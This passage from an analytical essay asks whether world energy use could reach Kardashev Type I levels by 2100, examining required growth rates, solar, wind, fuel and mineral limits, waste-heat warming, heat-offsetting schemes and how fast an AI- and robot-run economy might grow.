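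The choice of data matters less. Gurovich describes the series as counting solar and wind power by the electricity they produce. But according to a note in Our World in Data's *What's the difference between direct and substituted primary energy?* (2021), the site's energy data used the substitution method until August 2026, which counts this electricity by the fossil fuel a power station would have burned to generate it. That probably explains why Gurovich's total for 2024 is 8% higher than the Energy Institute's. Gurovich reports reaching the same conclusions with either method.

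Gurovich also concedes that the data cover one civilisation over six decades, and that a technological transition or expansion into space could restore exponential growth. Whether AI could bring about either change is therefore central here.

### The growth needed by 2100

The table below shows the steady growth rate needed to reach each level of power by 2100, starting from 20 TW in 2026.

| Power in 2100 | Growth per year | Doubling time | When growth was last that fast |
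|---|---|---|---|
| 56 TW | 1.4% | 50 years | The world, 2015–2025 |
| 87 TW | 2% | 35 years | Close to the world average since 1965 |
| 490 TW | 4.4% | 16 years | The world in the 1950s |
| 1 PW | 5.4% | 13 years | Single countries only |
| 10 PW (Type I) | 8.8% | 8.3 years | China, roughly, in 2000–2010 |
| 4 × 10²⁶ W (Type II) | 51% | 1.7 years | No large country |

If growth is linear instead, at Gurovich's 0.244 TW a year, the world will use only 38 TW in 2100. Past trends point to between 38 and 87 TW, or two to four times today's use. Even if energy use grew at the 1950s rate for the rest of the century, it would reach only a twentieth of the Type I level.

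China is the best precedent for faster growth in a large country. Its energy use more than doubled between 2000 and 2010, growing by roughly 8% to 9% a year, but growth slowed to less than 4% a year in the following decade. To reach Type I by 2100, the whole world would have to match the growth rate of China's fastest decade for 74 years. China was catching up, using technology that richer countries had already developed and selling to export markets, which the world as a whole can't do. In the final year alone, humanity would have to add about 800 TW, forty times its total energy use today.

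The economy would probably have to grow even faster than the energy supply. If energy intensity kept falling at its past rate of 1.1% a year, reaching Type I by 2100 would require GDP growth of about 10% a year, which would make the world economy more than 1,000 times its present size. An economy that shifted toward heavy industry could reach Type I with less GDP growth.

Growth could also speed up later in the century. If energy use grew 2% a year until 2050, it would then need to grow 12% a year to reach Type I by the end of the century. If it could double every year, the faster growth could start as late as the early 2090s. Whether humanity reaches Type I this century therefore depends almost entirely on whether something makes much faster growth possible in time, and very little on the growth rate of the next few years.

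## How much power could Earth supply?

Earth could supply a petawatt, fifty times what humanity uses now. Sunlight could provide that much indefinitely, but solar panels would have to cover about a sixth of the land. Even panels covering all the land would produce less than Type I power. Wind, rivers, tides and the Earth's heat could add much less, and known deposits of fuel would last only years or decades if they supplied a petawatt. Uranium and deuterium from seawater could last far longer, but nobody yet produces power from them on any scale.

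### From sunlight to electricity

Above the atmosphere, sunlight carries 1,361 watts per square metre (W/m²). Earth intercepts as much of it as a disc of 1.275 × 10¹⁴ square metres facing the Sun would, or 174 petawatts (PW). The planet's surface has four times the area of that disc, so the average over day, night and all latitudes is 340 W/m².

Clouds and air reflect or absorb more than half of this sunlight. *A fundamental look at supply side energy reserves for the planet* (2022) puts the amount that reaches the surface at 79 PW, an average of 155 W/m². Other estimates of the average are closer to 185 W/m². Land covers 149 million square kilometres, or 29% of the surface, and receives 23 to 28 PW.

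A sunny site gets about 200 W/m² of sunlight averaged over day and night. A 25% efficient panel turns that into 50 W/m² of electricity, and dust, heat and wiring resistance reduce this by about 20%, to 40 W/m². If panels covered all of Earth's land and averaged 40 W/m² everywhere, they would yield 6 PW, or 60% of the Type I threshold.

| Average power | Panel area at 40 W/m² | Share of land | Similar in size to |
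|---|---|---|---|
| 20 TW | 0.5 million km² | 0.3% | Spain |
| 100 TW | 2.5 million km² | 1.7% | Algeria |
| 1 PW | 25 million km² | 17% | North America |
| 6 PW | 149 million km² | 100% | All land |
| 10 PW (Type I) | 250 million km² | 168% | Half the Earth's surface |

These areas are on the low side, because much of the land is cloudier or nearer the poles than a sunny site. Panels on all the land would yield 4.6 to 5.5 PW at the average sunlight of 155 to 185 W/m². Storing power for the night also takes more panels. Cheap iron-air batteries return only about 55% of the energy put into them, so a system relying on them would need about a third more panel area.

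Better panels would help, but they would have to be 42% efficient to supply Type I power from land alone, even with 200 W/m² of sunlight everywhere. The best laboratory cells reach about 39% without concentrated light, using six light-absorbing layers. The theoretical limit for a two-layer cell is about 46%.

On the other hand, the table counts electricity, while today's 20 TW is mostly the energy in fuel before conversion losses. *A fundamental look at supply side energy reserves for the planet* estimates that solar power could meet the world's present primary energy demand 12 times over, or 27 times over if everything ran on electricity.

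Most published estimates of solar potential are well below 1 PW. *The Global Technical, Economic, and Feasible Potential of Renewable Electricity* (de La Beaumelle, Blok and colleagues, 2023) reviews studies of technical potential, the electricity that current or imminent technology could produce on suitable land. The estimates for large solar farms range from 101 to 13,600 petawatt-hours a year, or 12 TW to 1.6 PW. At 40 W/m², the farms would cover between 0.2% and 26% of Earth's land. The highest estimate is more than double the next, so all the others in the review are below 0.8 PW. The think tank Carbon Tracker estimated 5,800 petawatt-hours a year, or 0.66 PW, in a report covered by the Energy Institute.

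The estimates differ so much largely because researchers disagree about which land is suitable. Many leave out protected areas, for example. A petawatt of solar power is physically possible, but it would require land that most of these researchers ruled out.

### Farmland, nature and the oceans

The 25 million square kilometres needed for a petawatt is more than the world's cropland, which covers about 16 million. Pasture covers roughly 32 million, forests 40 million, and deserts and other barren land 28 million. In principle, a petawatt could come almost entirely from barren land, much of which is very sunny. But this would mean covering nearly every desert on Earth, where plants, animals and people live, and sending much of the power thousands of kilometres.

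Pasture is the largest alternative. Some of it could hold both solar panels and livestock, though widely spaced panels yield less power per square kilometre. Factories could also free farmland by using electricity to make food or animal feed. Crops convert at most a few per cent of the energy in sunlight into chemical energy, while solar panels and water-splitting equipment can store about 10% as hydrogen. Turning the hydrogen into food loses some of that advantage, and people may not want to eat food made this way.

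Increasing supply from 1 PW to 6 PW would leave no land for forests, farms or open country. People's unwillingness to give up that land would limit supply well before that point.

The oceans cover 71% of Earth's surface and have fewer owners than the land. Companies already float panels on reservoirs and in sheltered coastal water. The open ocean is harder, because platforms would have to survive storms and salt. They would also have to send their power ashore or use it there, and they would shade the plankton that most marine life depends on. If panels on land supplied 6 PW, reaching Type I would take another 100 million square kilometres of panels at sea, covering more than a quarter of the ocean.

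Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note about robots that build more robots, say world energy use could grow by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. Sunlight on Earth could support the lower figure at most. Solar panels covering the planet's entire surface, land and sea, would yield about 20 PW at 40 W/m², a thousand times today's use. A ten-thousandfold increase would require 200 PW, more than all the sunlight that reaches the planet. Covering the Earth with dark panels would also change how much heat it absorbs.

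### Wind, rivers, tides and the Earth's heat

The Sun heats the tropics more than the poles, and the atmosphere works like a heat engine, turning a small part of the heat that flows between them into wind. Stronger winds carry more heat, which reduces the temperature difference that drives them and so limits how much wind energy the atmosphere can generate. Kleidon (2020), in *Physical limits of wind energy within the atmosphere*, calculates a maximum of about 1.7 W/m² averaged over the globe, or 870 TW. Rates inferred from observations are higher, at 2.1 to 2.5 W/m², or about 1,070 to 1,280 TW, so the calculated maximum is better treated as a good approximation than as a strict limit.

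Turbines could capture only part of this energy, because much of it is high above them. Large wind farms also produce less per square kilometre than small ones. According to Kleidon, wind near the surface loses and regains its energy over distances of about 100 km, so turbines spread over a larger region draw on the same limited supply.

The table compares rough physical ceilings with the range of technical potentials that de La Beaumelle and colleagues collected.

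| Source | Physical ceiling | Technical potential (electricity) |
|---|---|---|
| Wind | About 1,000 TW | 3–150 TW |
| Heat from the Earth's interior | 47 TW | 0.03–180 TW |
| Rivers | About 10 TW | 0.4–3 TW |
| Tides | About 4 TW | 0.001–0.1 TW |

Rivers could supply at most the energy released each year as all the water that runs off the land, about 40,000 cubic kilometres, descends from an average height of roughly 800 metres. Tides could supply at most the power they already lose to friction.

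The highest estimate for geothermal electricity, 180 TW, is almost four times the next highest and nearly four times the flow of heat out of the Earth. Power plants could produce that much only by cooling the rock around them faster than heat from below could replace it, so they would be using up a stock of energy, like a fuel. *The global technical, economic, and feasible potential of renewable electricity* (2024), a summary of the same review, says the potential could exceed 11 TW if enhanced geothermal systems, which fracture hot rock and pump water through it, prove sustainable.

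Together, these sources would supply about a third of a petawatt at the top of their ranges. They could replace fossil fuels at today's demand, but a petawatt economy would also need solar or nuclear power.

### How long fuels would last

The table shows how long different fuels would last at a constant rate of use, counting the heat they release.

| Fuel | At 20 TW | At 1 PW |
|---|---|---|
| Coal, oil and gas reserves | 65 years | 16 months |
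| Coal, oil and gas resources | 490 years or more | 10 years or more |
| Uranium deposits, today's reactors | 6 years | 6 weeks |
| Uranium deposits, breeder reactors | 1,000 years | 20 years |
| Thorium deposits, breeder reactors | 760 years | 15 years |
| Uranium in seawater, breeder reactors | 570,000 years | 11,000 years |
| Lithium reserves, for fusion | 1,100 years | 22 years |
| Deuterium in seawater, for fusion | 25 billion years | 500 million years |

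Reserves are deposits that companies can profitably extract now, while resources also include those that might become worth extracting. Fossil fuel reserves hold about 1,300 terawatt-years of heat. If power plants turned half of that heat into electricity, the total would be consistent with Carbon Tracker's statement that burning all the reserves would generate as much power as its figure for solar electricity, 5,800 petawatt-hours. Fossil fuel resources contain at least 7.5 times as much carbon as reserves, but burning them would release enormous amounts of carbon dioxide.

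The nuclear figures depend mostly on the type of reactor. Today's reactors split about 0.6% of the uranium mined for them. Breeder reactors turn the rest into fuel they can split, and could do the same with thorium. The table assumes that breeders use all the uranium and thorium in identified deposits, which hold about 8 million tonnes of uranium and 6 million tonnes of thorium.

Uranium totals also depend on which sources they include. IEA SHC's *A Fundamental Look at Supply Side Energy Reserves for the Planet* (2015) counts speculative deposits and uranium extractable from phosphates, but not seawater. The oceans contain about 4.5 billion tonnes of uranium, more than 500 times the identified deposits, at a concentration of around three parts per billion.

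Fusion joins light nuclei instead of splitting heavy ones. The easiest reaction uses deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Tritium is very scarce in nature, so power plants would have to make it from lithium. The table assumes they use only the rarer isotope, lithium-6. Fusing deuterium with itself would remove the need for lithium, but it is much harder.

Fuel stocks would run out much sooner if energy use grew. If it started at 20 TW and doubled every year, fossil reserves would last five and a half years instead of 65, and uranium deposits used in breeder reactors would last nine and a half years instead of 1,000.

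### Minerals for a petawatt of solar power

The metals used in solar equipment might run out, even though sunlight won't. The following estimates are for a solar power system designed to use as little material as possible. Its panels are plastic films containing two thin layers of perovskite, a type of crystal that absorbs light strongly. The totals also cover cables, power converters and iron-air batteries. All masses are in millions of tonnes.

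| Element | 18 TW | 100 TW | 1 PW | 6 PW | Reserves | Resources | Demand equals reserves at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.06 | 0.31 | 3.1 | 18.3 | Up to 0.19 | No estimate | 61 TW |
| Iodine | 1.6 | 9.1 | 90.8 | 541 | 6.3 | 90,000 or more | 69 TW |
| Tin | 0.22 | 1.2 | 12.4 | 73.9 | 6.0 | No estimate | 480 TW |
| Nickel | 4.7 | 25.9 | 259 | 1,546 | 140 | 350 or more | 540 TW |
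| Copper | 15.9 | 88.4 | 884 | 5,269 | 980 | 1,500 | 1.1 PW |
| Lead | 1.1 | 6.1 | 60.6 | 361 | 95 | 2,000 or more | 1.6 PW |
| Iron | 495 | 2,751 | 27,512 | 163,971 | 87,000 | 260,000 or more | 3.2 PW |
| Zinc | 0.38 | 2.1 | 21.0 | 125 | 240 | 1,900 | 11 PW |
| Carbon | 67 | 374 | 3,741 | 22,294 | 1,000,000 | 7,500,000 or more | 270 PW |

Caesium and iodine run short first, at three to four times today's power use. Tin and nickel follow at around half a petawatt. Copper reserves would be enough for 1.1 PW, and identified copper resources for 1.7 PW. Flanagan (2026), in *Copper*, reports an estimated further 3.5 billion tonnes in undiscovered deposits. If those deposits exist and miners can extract them all, copper wouldn't run out until solar panels covered almost all the land.

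A separate study supports the figures for caesium and iodine. Wagner, Suo and colleagues (2024), in *The resource demands of multi-terawatt-scale perovskite tandem photovoltaics*, modelled a world with 84.5 TW of solar capacity in 2100, measured at peak output in full sun. Panels like those above deliver about a sixth of their peak on average, so this equals about 13.5 TW of continuous power. In that scenario, solar panels would contain up to 15.3% of the world's iodine reserves and 12.1% of its caesium reserves. If use grew in proportion to power, iodine reserves would run out near 90 TW of continuous power and caesium reserves near 110 TW.

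### What reserves leave out

Using up today's reserves of a mineral would not use up the mineral itself. In its annual summary of mineral supplies, the United States Geological Survey (USGS, 2026) compares reserves to a working inventory, because mining companies look for and prove new deposits only as they need them. In 1970, world copper reserves were about 280 million tonnes. Miners have since produced 712 million tonnes, yet reserves in 2024 were 980 million. Reserves grow when companies discover new deposits, or when higher prices or better technology make known ones worth mining.

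An element's reserves can be a tiny fraction of the total amount on Earth. *Iodine* (Schnebele, 2026) puts iodine reserves at more than 6.3 million tonnes and the amount in the oceans at about 90 billion tonnes. Seawater contains only 0.06 parts per million of iodine, so getting enough for a petawatt would mean processing at least 1.5 million cubic kilometres of it, about 0.1% of the ocean. Raising that much water by ten metres would take less energy than the finished system would produce in two days. The difficulty would be building enough extraction plants, or growing enough seaweed, which can concentrate iodine to 0.45% of its dry weight.

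The supply of tin is less certain, because a petawatt would require 43 years of production at the recent rate of about 290,000 tonnes a year. Friedline (2026), in *Tin*, describes world resources as extensive and able to sustain that rate well into the future.

Caesium has the weakest supply. Tuck (2026), in *Cesium*, estimates reserves at less than 200,000 tonnes of caesium oxide and finds no official production data. Rubidium can often replace it but is no easier to get. But perovskite panels can do without either. Wagner and colleagues report that researchers have made two-layer perovskite cells without caesium, using organic compounds made from common industrial chemicals.

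Substitution can also move a shortage from one element to another. Solar cells need a transparent layer that conducts electricity, and many perovskite cells use indium for it. In Wagner and colleagues' scenario, this would take 18 times the known reserves of indium. Tin oxide also works, but would use 18% of tin reserves at only 13.5 TW of average power. The light design above avoids both problems by using zinc oxide containing a little aluminium. Aluminium is also far more abundant than copper and, according to Flanagan, can replace it in power cables and electrical equipment.

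Wagner and colleagues find no replacement for iodine in perovskite panels, so if iodine ran short, manufacturers would have to switch to another kind of panel, such as silicon. Silicon is abundant, but today's silicon panels take much more energy to make than perovskite ones.

Davidson and Hadshar expect substitution, efficiency and better mining to overcome shortages, as they have throughout the history of economic growth. They also note that the human body is made mostly of common elements such as carbon, oxygen and nitrogen, so capable machines needn't depend on rare ones. These are good reasons to doubt that a shortage of any single element would permanently stop a solar build-out, but they are weaker evidence about a fast one, because miners and engineers had decades to respond to past shortages. Building a petawatt of solar in ten years would take 88 million tonnes of copper a year,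 nearly four times what the world's mines produce now, and about 9 million tonnes of iodine a year, more than 250 times current output outside the United States.

Mining would have to continue after the system was complete, because the light design saves material partly by using parts that last only about a year. Even if recyclers recovered 95% of the copper each time, a petawatt system would lose 44 million tonnes a year, almost twice what mines produce today. Parts that lasted 25 years would need far less replacement copper, even if they were several times heavier, so a civilisation that had stopped growing would have good reason to switch to them.

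## How much heat could Earth shed?

If humanity used a petawatt of power from fuels, the heat would warm the Earth by about 0.6 °C directly, and by about 1.6 °C once the climate had fully responded. For Type I power, the figures are about 6 °C and 16 °C, and 16 °C of warming would make most of the planet too hot for people. Solar panels on dark ground add much less heat than fuels, but they lose much of this advantage in bright deserts.

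### Why used energy ends as heat

A car engine turns about a quarter of its fuel's energy into motion and loses the rest as heat. The motion then becomes heat in the brakes, the tyres and the air. Computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat within moments, and light warms whatever it falls on. Flanner, Lawrence and colleagues estimate in *Integrating anthropogenic heat flux with global climate models* (2009) that the planet absorbs 99.9% of the light from an LED.

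A civilisation releases heat at almost the same rate as it uses energy. A little energy stays in products. Steiglechner (2018), in *Estimating global warming from anthropogenic heat emissions*, reports that 6% of fossil fuel energy goes into materials such as wax and tar. Efficient machines reduce the heat released only if people use less energy in total, because the energy that does useful work also becomes heat.

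Carbon dioxide warms the planet by absorbing infrared radiation from the surface, which slows the escape of heat to space, and it can keep doing so for centuries. Waste heat, by contrast, adds heat directly, and only while the machines are running.

Scientists compare waste heat and greenhouse gases as forcings, meaning changes to the planet's energy balance in watts per square metre. Spread over Earth's 510 million square kilometres, 20 TW of waste heat comes to 0.04 W/m². *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) compares this with 2.7 W/m² from greenhouse gases, so waste heat is a minor cause of global warming today.

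### A simple energy balance

Balbi and Lingam estimate the warming from the balance between the energy the Earth absorbs and the energy it radiates. Without waste heat, the balance is

(1 − A)S/4 = τσT₀⁴

The left side is absorbed sunlight per square metre. S is the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere, 1,361 W/m², and dividing it by 4 gives the average over the whole globe. A is Earth's albedo, the share of sunlight it reflects, about 0.3. The result is 238 W/m².

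The right side is the heat that escapes to space. T₀ is the average surface temperature, 288 kelvin (15 °C). σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ in these units, which relates an object's temperature to the heat it radiates. τ is the share of the surface's radiation that gets through the atmosphere. Steiglechner uses the same kind of model and sets τ at 0.61.

Now add waste heat of Q watts per square metre. The surface warms by ΔT until it radiates the extra heat away:

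(1 − A)S/4 + Q = τσ(T₀ + ΔT)⁴

Dividing the second equation by the first removes τ and σ, which the model assumes stay the same. Taking the fourth root then gives

ΔT/T₀ = (1 + 4Q/((1 − A)S))^(1/4) − 1

For 1 PW, Q is 1.96 W/m² and 4Q/((1 − A)S) is 0.0082. The fourth root of 1.0082 is about 1.00205, so the temperature rises by 0.205% of 288 kelvin, or 0.6 °C. The table gives the direct warming and the warming after climate feedbacks for other levels of power. These figures apply if all the energy adds to the sunlight the Earth already absorbs.

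| Power | Heat (W/m²) | Direct warming | Warming with feedbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 TW | 0.04 | 0.01 °C | 0.03 °C |
| 200 TW | 0.4 | 0.1 °C | 0.3 °C |
| 1 PW | 2.0 | 0.6 °C | 1.6 °C |
| 6 PW | 12 | 3.5 °C | 9.5 °C |
| 10 PW (Type I) | 20 | 5.8 °C | 16 °C |

### Climate feedbacks

Balbi and Lingam's formula leaves out the ways warming causes more warming. Warmer air holds more water vapour, a greenhouse gas, and melting ice exposes darker land and sea. *Climate and Energy Assessment of SPS and Alternatives*, a 1980 study of solar power satellites, suggested that clouds might partly offset the warming by reflecting more sunlight. Later research has found that changes in clouds probably add to the warming.

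Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air eventually warms the Earth by 3 °C, according to a standard estimate that includes these feedbacks. That doubling adds a forcing of about 3.7 W/m², so each watt per square metre causes 0.81 °C of warming, compared with 0.30 °C in the simple formula. The last column of the table uses the 0.81 °C figure. The likely range for a doubling is 2.5 to 4 °C, which would mean 1.3 to 2.1 °C of warming at a petawatt.

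The Type I figure is much less certain because a forcing of 20 W/m² equals more than five doublings of carbon dioxide, and the climate may not respond proportionally to such a large change.

Steiglechner tested a smaller increase in more detailed models. One divided the Earth into bands of latitude. Raising waste heat tenfold, from 0.034 to 0.34 W/m², caused 0.10 °C of warming in a version where the ice was fixed and 0.22 °C in one where its northern edge retreated by two degrees of latitude as the planet warmed. In some versions the ice disappeared and the planet warmed by 2 to 3 °C, but Steiglechner considered these too unstable to be realistic. A more complex model, with a simulated ocean, warmed by 0.1 to 0.2 °C. This is somewhat less than the 0.25 °C the standard estimate implies, partly because the ocean was still absorbing heat.

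### Cities and continents

Waste heat is already significant where people use a lot of energy. Skeptical Science's *Greenhouse warming 100 times greater than waste heat* gives 15 to 50 W/m² for typical cities and several hundred for the centres of some large, cold cities. Flanner and colleagues give 4.2 W/m² for the Netherlands and 0.68 for western Europe. According to UCAR's *Anthropogenic Heat Flux*, waste heat in the continental United States and western Europe is up to 40% of the local forcing from carbon dioxide.

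A Type I civilisation would release as much heat per square metre over the whole globe, oceans included, as a typical city does now. Cities lose much of their heat to cooler air from outside, but a planet can lose heat only to space.

To simulate regional effects, Flanner and colleagues divided each country's non-renewable energy use among its districts by population and added the heat to the lowest layer of air in a global climate model. Heat at the levels of 2005 and 2040 caused no significant continental-scale warming, but a scenario for 2100 warmed parts of continents by 0.4 to 0.9 °C. The heat in that scenario averages 0.19 W/m² worldwide, or about 97 TW in total, which would raise the global average temperature by only 0.15 °C, even with feedbacks.

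*Seasonal Climatic Effects and Feedbacks* (2018) cites one simulation in which today's heat contributes to winter warming over northern Asia and North America, and another in which it alters atmospheric circulation. These results are harder to confirm because regional weather naturally varies a lot.

Flanner and colleagues found significant local warming wherever waste heat exceeded 3 W/m². If people used a petawatt entirely on land, waste heat there would average 6.7 W/m², so regional effects would be much larger than the global average.

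### How soon growth could overheat the planet

The Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko raised the problem in the 1969 work that introduced his energy-balance model. Steiglechner quotes his premise: "All the energy used by man is transformed into heat". Budyko expected continued growth in energy use to start melting the polar ice in the "comparatively near future".

In 1975 the astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner took 1 °C as the most warming humanity should allow and calculated that releasing 2.1 PW of heat would cause it. *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (Mullan and Haqq-Misra, 2018) reports that he expected the world to reach this level in about 2050. He assumed growth of 7% a year, based on Western economies during a boom. At 2% a year from today's level, the world would reach 2.1 PW in about 2260.

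In a 2008 paper, restated in *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society* (2014), the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson calculated how soon waste heat would warm the Earth if non-renewable energy use kept growing by 2% a year and people captured all their greenhouse gases. The warming would reach 3 °C in about 280 years and 10 °C in about 350. With slower growth in rich countries, and faster growth in poor ones until they caught up, the times became 320 and 450 years. Feedbacks would shorten these times, because they reduce the power needed for a given amount of warming, so Chaisson is wrong to cite them as a reason for calling the times lower limits.

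Common Dreams' *Other Global Warming* (2009), a reposted Boston Globe article, quotes critics of Chaisson's paper. One thought that energy use might level off and that machines would become more efficient, and others said the subject distracted from greenhouse gases. These were reasonable points about the coming decades, but they don't affect how much warming using a petawatt would cause.

Mullan and Haqq-Misra took their limits from research on heat stress in mammals, which suggests that people could not endure the heat in much of the tropics after about 7 °C of warming, or in most of the world after about 12 °C. In their model, which has no feedbacks, Earth warms by 7 °C at 12 PW and by 12 °C at 22 PW. At 2% growth, humanity would reach the higher limit in 2370. With the standard climate sensitivity, the two limits fall to about 4.4 and 7.5 PW, both below Type I.

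Balbi and Lingam find that an Earth-like planet would become uninhabitable within about 1,000 years if its inhabitants' energy use grew by 1% a year. They count from the start of exponential growth, but *Projections of Earth's technosphere* describes the same result as 1,000 years from today, which can't be right for Earth. After 1,000 years of 1% growth, energy use would rise from 20 TW to about 420 PW. Balbi and Lingam's formula gives 130 °C of warming at that level, so conditions would have become unbearable centuries earlier.

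Growth of 1% a year for a thousand years amounts to 14.4 doublings. If energy use doubled every year, the same growth would take about 14 years. Of those 14.4 doublings, about five have already happened since 1800, which leaves nine or ten. The next table shows how many years it would take to reach three levels of warming, starting from today's 20 TW.

| Growth per year | 2 °C with feedbacks (1.3 PW) | 12 °C with feedbacks (7.5 PW) | 12 °C direct warming (22 PW) |
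|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 420 | 600 | 700 |
| 2% | 210 | 300 | 350 |
| 10% | 43 | 62 | 73 |
| 100% (doubling yearly) | 6 | 8.6 | 10 |

With yearly doubling, feedbacks change when the Earth reaches 12 °C of warming by less than two years. The ocean takes time to heat up, so it would delay the warming, but not for long. If all the waste heat of a Type I civilisation went into the top 50 metres of the ocean, that layer would warm by about 4 °C a year.

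### Does solar power escape the limit?

Chaisson argues that the amount of heat added depends on the energy source, because sunlight warms the Earth whether or not anyone uses it first. A solar panel only moves some of that heat from where it stands to where people use the electricity. The same is true of wind and hydroelectric power. According to Flanner and colleagues, geothermal plants do add heat, because they bring it to the surface faster than it would otherwise arrive.

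But a panel is often darker than the ground it covers, and then it absorbs sunlight that the ground would have reflected. The extra heat per unit of electricity is

(albedo of the ground − albedo of the panel) / efficiency

A solar panel might convert 25% of sunlight into electricity and reflect 10%. Dark ground, such as grassland, might reflect 15%. For every 100 units of sunlight, the panel absorbs 5 units more than the grass did and produces 25 units of electricity, so it adds 0.2 units of heat per unit of electricity. Bright desert sand might reflect 40%, so a panel there absorbs 30 units more than the sand did and adds 1.2 units of heat per unit of electricity.

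Steiglechner estimates that fossil-fuelled power stations release about three units of heat for every unit of electricity, including the heat released when the electricity is used. Nuclear plants release a similar amount. The table compares the effects of producing a petawatt of electricity from each source.

| Source of electricity | Heat added per unit of electricity | Warming at 1 PW, with feedbacks |
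|---|---|---|
| Panels on dark ground | 0.2 | 0.3 °C |
| Panels on bright desert | 1.2 | 1.9 °C |
| Fossil-fuelled or nuclear plants | About 3 | About 5 °C |

Clouds and air absorb some of the light that bright ground reflects, so the real figures for panels would be a little lower, but losses from dust and wiring would raise them by about a quarter. The barren land that could hold a petawatt of panels is also where they would add the most heat. Open water reflects only about 6% of sunlight, less than these panels do, so panels at sea could slightly cool the planet.

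The published models give a different impression because they count all the sunlight that panels absorb as energy used. Balbi and Lingam's solar formula and Mullan and Haqq-Misra's both do this. In Mullan and Haqq-Misra's, perfectly black collectors warm the Earth by 12 °C when they absorb 69 PW, three times the limit for other energy sources. But panels that turned a quarter of that sunlight into electricity would supply only 17 PW. Mullan and Haqq-Misra also compare the collectors' albedo with that of the whole planet, 0.31, which includes clouds and is higher than the albedo of most land or sea.

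Their model does confirm that collectors as bright as the surface they replace add no heat. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* is therefore wrong to suggest that using energy warms the planet regardless of the source. Manufacturers could also make panels brighter without reducing their output. About a fifth of the energy in sunlight is at wavelengths too long for silicon to turn into electricity. A panel that reflected all of this light would have an albedo of about 0.3, and in a bright desert it would add only 0.4 units of heat per unit of electricity.

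### Reflecting more sunlight

Earth could also absorb less sunlight elsewhere. Its albedo would have to rise from 0.300 to 0.306 to cancel the heat from a petawatt, and to 0.358 for Type I. This would keep the average temperature unchanged, so it would also prevent most of the feedbacks.

Painting or covering land is an inefficient way to reflect more sunlight. Making sunny ground 40 percentage points more reflective would send back about 80 W/m² more. Even if all of that light escaped to space, offsetting a petawatt of heat would take 12.5 million square kilometres, and offsetting the heat of a Type I civilization would take 125 million, most of the world's land. The white surfaces would compete with panels, farms and forests for land.

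Aircraft could instead spread fine reflective particles in the stratosphere, the layer of air above most weather. The particles fall out within a year or two, so aircraft would have to keep replacing them. If the flights stopped while energy use stayed high, the planet would warm quickly.

Sunshades in space would avoid putting anything in the air. They could sit about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth, near a point where gravity would help keep them between Earth and the Sun. Offsetting a petawatt of heat would mean blocking 0.8% of sunlight, which would take at least a million square kilometres of shade. Offsetting the heat from a Type I civilisation would take about ten million square kilometres, roughly the area of Canada.

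Mullan and Haqq-Misra argue that such projects can't remove the limit on energy use, but their own equation allows the limit to rise a long way. Each watt of sunlight blocked makes room for a watt of waste heat. The Earth absorbs 121 PW of sunlight, so humanity could in principle release twelve times Type I power without warming the planet, but blocking that much sunlight would leave it in permanent darkness. Filtering out only infrared light, which plants don't use for photosynthesis, could make room for roughly half as much waste heat. An economy whose energy use doubled every year would go from Type I to 121 PW in less than four years.

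Even if sunshades offset all the waste heat, the climate would still change. The shades would cool the tropics most, where sunlight is strongest, while waste heat would warm industrial regions day and night. Rainfall would probably change too, and governments might disagree about who should control the shades.

### A thinner greenhouse

Removing carbon dioxide from the air would let heat escape more easily. Each halving of its concentration has the opposite effect to a doubling, so it would offset 3.7 W/m², or 1.9 PW, of waste heat. Lowering the concentration from about 430 parts per million today to the pre-industrial 280 would offset about 1.2 PW.

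This would mean removing about 1,200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, and perhaps as much again that the oceans and land would release as the concentration fell. At about 9 billion joules per tonne, close to what today's capture machines use, removing both amounts would take about eight months of a petawatt economy's energy output. An economy of that size could supply the energy, but building the machines and storing the gas would be enormous tasks.

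Offsetting the heat from a Type I civilisation by removing carbon dioxide would require lowering its atmospheric concentration to about 11 parts per million. Many plants, including wheat and rice, grow very poorly below about 150 parts per million, and going that low would offset only 2.9 PW. Removing methane and other greenhouse gases would help, but not by nearly enough to make up the difference.

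### Moving industry off the planet

Factories and computers in space could radiate their heat without warming the Earth. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* suggests that the need to shed heat might itself push a civilisation to spread out. Balbi and Lingam estimate that a civilisation confined to its planet could reach a Kardashev index of about 0.85 to 0.9, or 0.3 to 1 PW. This limit is cautious because that much power would cause only 0.5 to 1.6 °C of warming, even with feedbacks, and because the estimate doesn't allow for sunshades or panels that add little heat.

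Energy sent down from space adds to the heat on Earth, so moving only the power stations into space would not solve the problem. Chaisson calculates that collecting an extra 4% of the Earth's sunlight in space and beaming it to the surface would warm the planet by 3 °C, and an extra 14% by 10 °C. A receiver that turned 85% of a microwave beam into electricity would add about 1.2 units of heat for each unit of electricity, as much as panels in a bright desert but less than half as much as a nuclear plant. If orbiting mirrors lit up solar farms at night, a 25% efficient panel that absorbed 90% of the redirected light would add 3.6 units of heat per unit of electricity, more than a coal plant.

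## How fast could an economy run by AI and robots grow?

If AI and robots could do all the work in industry, physical output could double every nine months to two years using 2017 production methods, provided nearly all of it went into building more factories. If people consumed about half of it, doubling would take roughly one to four years. Both doubling times are much shorter than the 8.3 years that would take humanity to Type I by 2100. These figures assume full automation and an economy already reorganised to make machines, a change that would take several years.

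### Why automation would speed up growth

A company that buys twice as many machines usually needs about twice as many people to run them, and people, unlike machines, can't be manufactured. Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that this is why people now consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, while most investment only replaces worn-out equipment.

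Robots would remove this limit because factories can make them. An automated economy could put its output into more mines, power stations, factories and robots, which would produce still more, so growth would compound even without new inventions. In standard economic theory, the richest countries need new ideas to keep growing, but Binder replies that the theory assumes workers can't be manufactured.

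The argument requires AI that can do physical work as well as office work. Binder expects AGI to do both, because an AI that could do any remote job could also control a machine remotely. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, so machines can already do skilled work when a competent operator controls them. AI-controlled robots can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, but these tasks are much simpler than running a steelworks.

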